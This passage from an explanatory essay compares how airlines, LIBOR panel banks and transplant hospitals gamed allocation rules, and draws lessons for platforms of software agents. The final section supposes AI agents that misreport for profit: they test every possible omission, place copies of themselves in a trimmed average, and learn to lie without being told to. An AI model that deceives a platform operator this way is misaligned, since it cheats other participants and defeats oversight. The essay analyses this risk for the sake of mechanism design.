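| R's flight | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If P gives up slot 1, Q's second flight takes it, and P receives slot 7, which is no use to it. If P pretends that its cancelled flight is still coming, Q's second flight has to take Q's own free slot instead. R's flight then moves into slot 3, and P receives slot 4 in exchange, which is the slot it wants. P's flight lands one slot earlier, and each of the other three lands one slot later.

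Schummer told Kellogg Insight that an airline would have to run the calculations to find such an opportunity, and that the FAA would eventually notice that the plane had never taken off. He and Vohra thought the brief gain would not be worth the likely punishment. The US Department of Transportation had nevertheless worried about the problem before the reform, asking in a 1996 memo whether the system could detect an airline holding a slot it didn't plan to use.

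Schummer and Abizada (2017), in *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems*, allow for airlines that would delay a small plane to land a full one sooner. They consider rules that leave no airline worse off than with its starting slots and always produce an efficient schedule, in which no airline can gain without another losing. An airline can manipulate any such rule by deliberately delaying a flight, misstating how costly its delays are, or hiding a free slot. The FAA does not ask how costly each delay is, but even a rule that uses only the information the FAA collects cannot both protect each airline's starting position and rule out profitable deliberate delays.

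They do solve the cancellation problem, using a version of deferred acceptance, a matching rule in which no assignment is final until the end. Under their rule, an airline cannot gain by postponing a cancellation, even if it later recovers the hidden slot for its own use. But postponing leaves every other airline's flights in the same slots or later ones, so an airline that profits from its competitors' delays could still have reason to hide a cancellation.

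### Banks that estimated their own borrowing costs

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) determined interest payments on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of large banks reported the rates at which they could borrow from other banks. For a panel of 16, the British Bankers' Association's rule was to discard the four highest and four lowest answers and average the remaining eight. The banks held contracts whose payouts depended on this average.

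Discarding extreme answers limits how far one bank can move the rate but does not make honesty its best choice. Suppose sixteen banks' honest answers run from 3.01% to 3.16% in steps of 0.01, and the middle eight average 3.085%. The bank whose true cost is 3.03% reports 3.20% instead. The rule discards this answer, but 3.05% is now among the four lowest, so it drops out of the average and 3.13% comes in. The published rate rises to 3.095%. If the bank receives three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion, it gains $250,000.

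Taking the median would have had the same weakness. The middle-date rule for choosing a maintenance day produces honest answers because the agents are reporting which date they want. LIBOR's administrators asked the banks for a fact, but the banks had preferences about the final rate, so a bank could submit whatever number moved the rate in its favour.

In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to British and US authorities. Between January 2005 and May 2009, derivatives traders made at least 173 requests about dollar LIBOR to the employees who submitted the bank's answers, according to the final notice from Britain's Financial Services Authority. The traders wanted a higher or lower rate depending on their positions. Investigators also found that UBS traders had worked with brokers and other banks to influence the yen rate. Trimming offers little protection when several banks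 shift their answers together.

Barclays also had a motive for making low Libor submissions that was unrelated to its contracts. Each bank's submission was published under its name the same day, and during the financial crisis a high one suggested that lenders doubted the bank's health. Barclays managers told the submitters to keep their submissions low. Changing how the submissions were averaged could not have removed this motive, because it concerned the bank's own published figure. Martin Wheatley's 2012 review for the British government recommended delaying publication of individual submissions by three months.

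Enforcement seems to have reduced misreporting before the rule changed. Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, studied submissions from 2001 to 2012 and found patterns consistent with banks profiting from their LIBOR-related positions. The patterns were stronger for banks that regulators later punished, and they disappeared after investigations began in 2010. This fits audit theory, in which a large enough expected penalty can offset the gain from lying.

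But courts found it hard to define a false answer. Banks had to state the rate at which they could borrow, often when they had not borrowed at all. In 2022, a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader who had spent more than five years in prison, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury by saying that, as a matter of law, an answer influenced by trading interests was not genuine.

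Regulators first tried to keep LIBOR and base banks' answers on real transactions wherever possible, but there were too few transactions. In his 2017 speech *The Future of LIBOR*, Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gave the example of one combination of currency and loan length for which about a dozen banks submitted answers every working day. Those banks had made only 15 transactions of a suitable size in all of 2016.

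Regulators therefore moved contracts to rates that need no estimates. For dollars, the main replacement is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published since 2018. It is the volume-weighted median rate on overnight loans backed by US government bonds. The dollar LIBOR panel made its last submissions in June 2023. To move SOFR, a bank has to make real loans at unattractive rates in a market worth trillions of dollars, whereas submitting a false LIBOR estimate cost nothing. However, because the loans behind SOFR are secured and last one night, the rate shows little about how risky lenders consider the banks, which LIBOR was meant to measure.

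### Hospitals that kept the easy matches

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney their body would reject. Two such patient-donor pairs can exchange kidneys if each donor is a match for the other patient, and three pairs can do so in a circle. In the United States, national platforms search for exchanges among the pairs that hospitals submit. Hospitals can also arrange exchanges among their own patients, and a platform has no record of the pairs they don't submit.

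Suppose hospital H has two pairs that can exchange with each other. Hospital K has two pairs that can't exchange with each other but could join one of H's pairs in a three-way exchange. If both hospitals submit all their pairs, a platform that maximises transplants chooses the three-way exchange, and three patients receive kidneys, only one of whom is H's. If H withholds its pairs and exchanges between them, both of its patients receive kidneys and K's receive none. Withholding therefore gives H's patients one more transplant but reduces the total by one.

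The pairs that hospitals keep are often the ones a platform needs most. A donor with blood type O can give to patients of any blood type, unless a patient's antibodies prevent it, but a patient with type O needs a type O donor. Hospitals that match their easy pairs internally leave the platform with mostly hard ones. *Free Riding and Participation in Large Scale, Multi-Hospital Kidney Exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2014) reports that hospitals were already matching easy pairs internally.

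Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, found that hospitals arranged most US exchange transplants internally. They estimate that fixing the market's failures would increase exchange transplants by 30% to 63%. This figure includes both the effect of strategic withholding and the exchanges that hospitals forgo because they bear costs, such as platform fees, while their patients receive most of the benefit.

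Ashlagi and Roth consider a platform that guarantees each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. In the example, the guarantee would force the platform to carry out H's exchange and lose the third transplant. In a large pool, however, the platform can usually find another match for the patient left out of the three-way exchange. Ashlagi and Roth prove that the guarantee leads to only a small loss of transplants in almost every large pool. The guarantee alone does not make hospitals submit every pair, so they also propose a mechanism that rewards hospitals for submitting easy-to-match pairs by giving their hard-to-match patients a better chance of a transplant.

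Agarwal and colleagues recommend a points system. A hospital earns points according to how many additional transplants its pairs make possible, and spends points when its own patients receive kidneys. H could then submit its easy pairs and use the credit for a patient who is hard to match. The system would reward a pair with an O donor more than a pair that adds little to the pool, whereas platforms at the time under-rewarded hospitals for their most useful pairs. But Agarwal and colleagues calculated the gains from a model based on past transplants and did not observe hospitals using such a system. They conclude that a full remedy requires either better rules together with changes in how insurers and others pay for exchanges, or a requirement that every hospital take part.

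Points can compensate a hospital for giving up a transplant, but not the patient who would have received it. A surgeon with two patients who could receive kidneys this week may refuse to make one of them wait in exchange for points that will help someone else next year.

### Why some changes worked better than others

The FAA made the largest difference by separating two uses of the same report. Under the old procedure, it used an airline's estimated arrival time both to predict when a plane could land and to set the airline's place in line. Ration-by-schedule sets that place from a published timetable, so the airline can update its estimate without losing its place. The repair platform could do the same for jobs that agents have already won. If A reports that it will be two hours late, the operator could swap A's appointment for a later one instead of sending A to the back of the queue.

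This reform needed no payments, which suited the airlines. Schummer and Vohra note that the industry has avoided buying and selling slots, partly because an airline's bids could reveal what its slots are worth. But the timetable is a reliable record only if airlines don't list flights they never intend to fly, and the 1996 memo raised the possibility that they would create extra flights to abuse the system.

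The LIBOR reformers had no such way to separate the two uses. LIBOR was calculated from the banks' answers, so any average that changed with honest answers could also change with false ones. An operator that set repair fees from the trimmed average of agents' reported costs would have the same problem. It could use the prices of completed repairs instead, but these would include the agents' profits, and there might be too few prices to average for a rare type of repair.

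Kidney platforms face a different obstacle, because rules for submitted pairs can't directly check the pairs that hospitals withhold. Developers could similarly keep easy, profitable repairs for their own customers and send the platform only the jobs their agents can't handle. The operator might offer credit for useful jobs, but it would first have to estimate how much each one helps the other participants. Agarwal and colleagues were able to find internal exchanges afterwards in transplant records, but private repairs may leave no record that an outsider can see.

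### What carries over to software agents

Speed makes some of these manipulations easier. To exploit Compression, an airline had to predict how hiding one slot would change a chain of exchanges, while the FAA typically ran the procedure every hour, and sometimes every 15 minutes. A software agent that knew enough about the other participants could test every possible omission in moments. Schummer argued that the calculation would deter airlines, but there is little reason to expect it to deter agents. His other argument could still apply to agents, because an operator can check automatically whether an agent started its job on time.

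The loss from Ashlagi and Roth's guarantee is small only when the pool is large, and a busy agent platform might provide a large enough pool. But agents also submit far more reports than a bank's employees could, so gains from misreporting that are too small to tempt a person can add up.

Copies of an agent threaten a trimmed average more than independent banks did. If one developer controlled five of 16 submissions and placed all five at the top, the rule would discard four and include the fifth. Each bank on the LIBOR panel made one submission, so a trader who wanted to influence several had to persuade people at other banks, and those conversations left evidence for investigators.

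Reputation and personal liability carry over less well to AI agents. Airlines and the FAA negotiated the landing-slot reform through regular meetings, and Ball and colleagues think this continuing contact was probably the most vital part of the reform. An agent can escape a bad reputation more easily than an airline can, although its developer may still have a reputation to protect. Individual bank employees faced dismissal and prison, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the threat of large penalties and lost reputation deterred manipulation. Courts can still punish a developer or an employee who tells an agent to lie. But the case against Barclays relied heavily on written requests from traders, and an agent trained on profit could learn to misreport without any such request.
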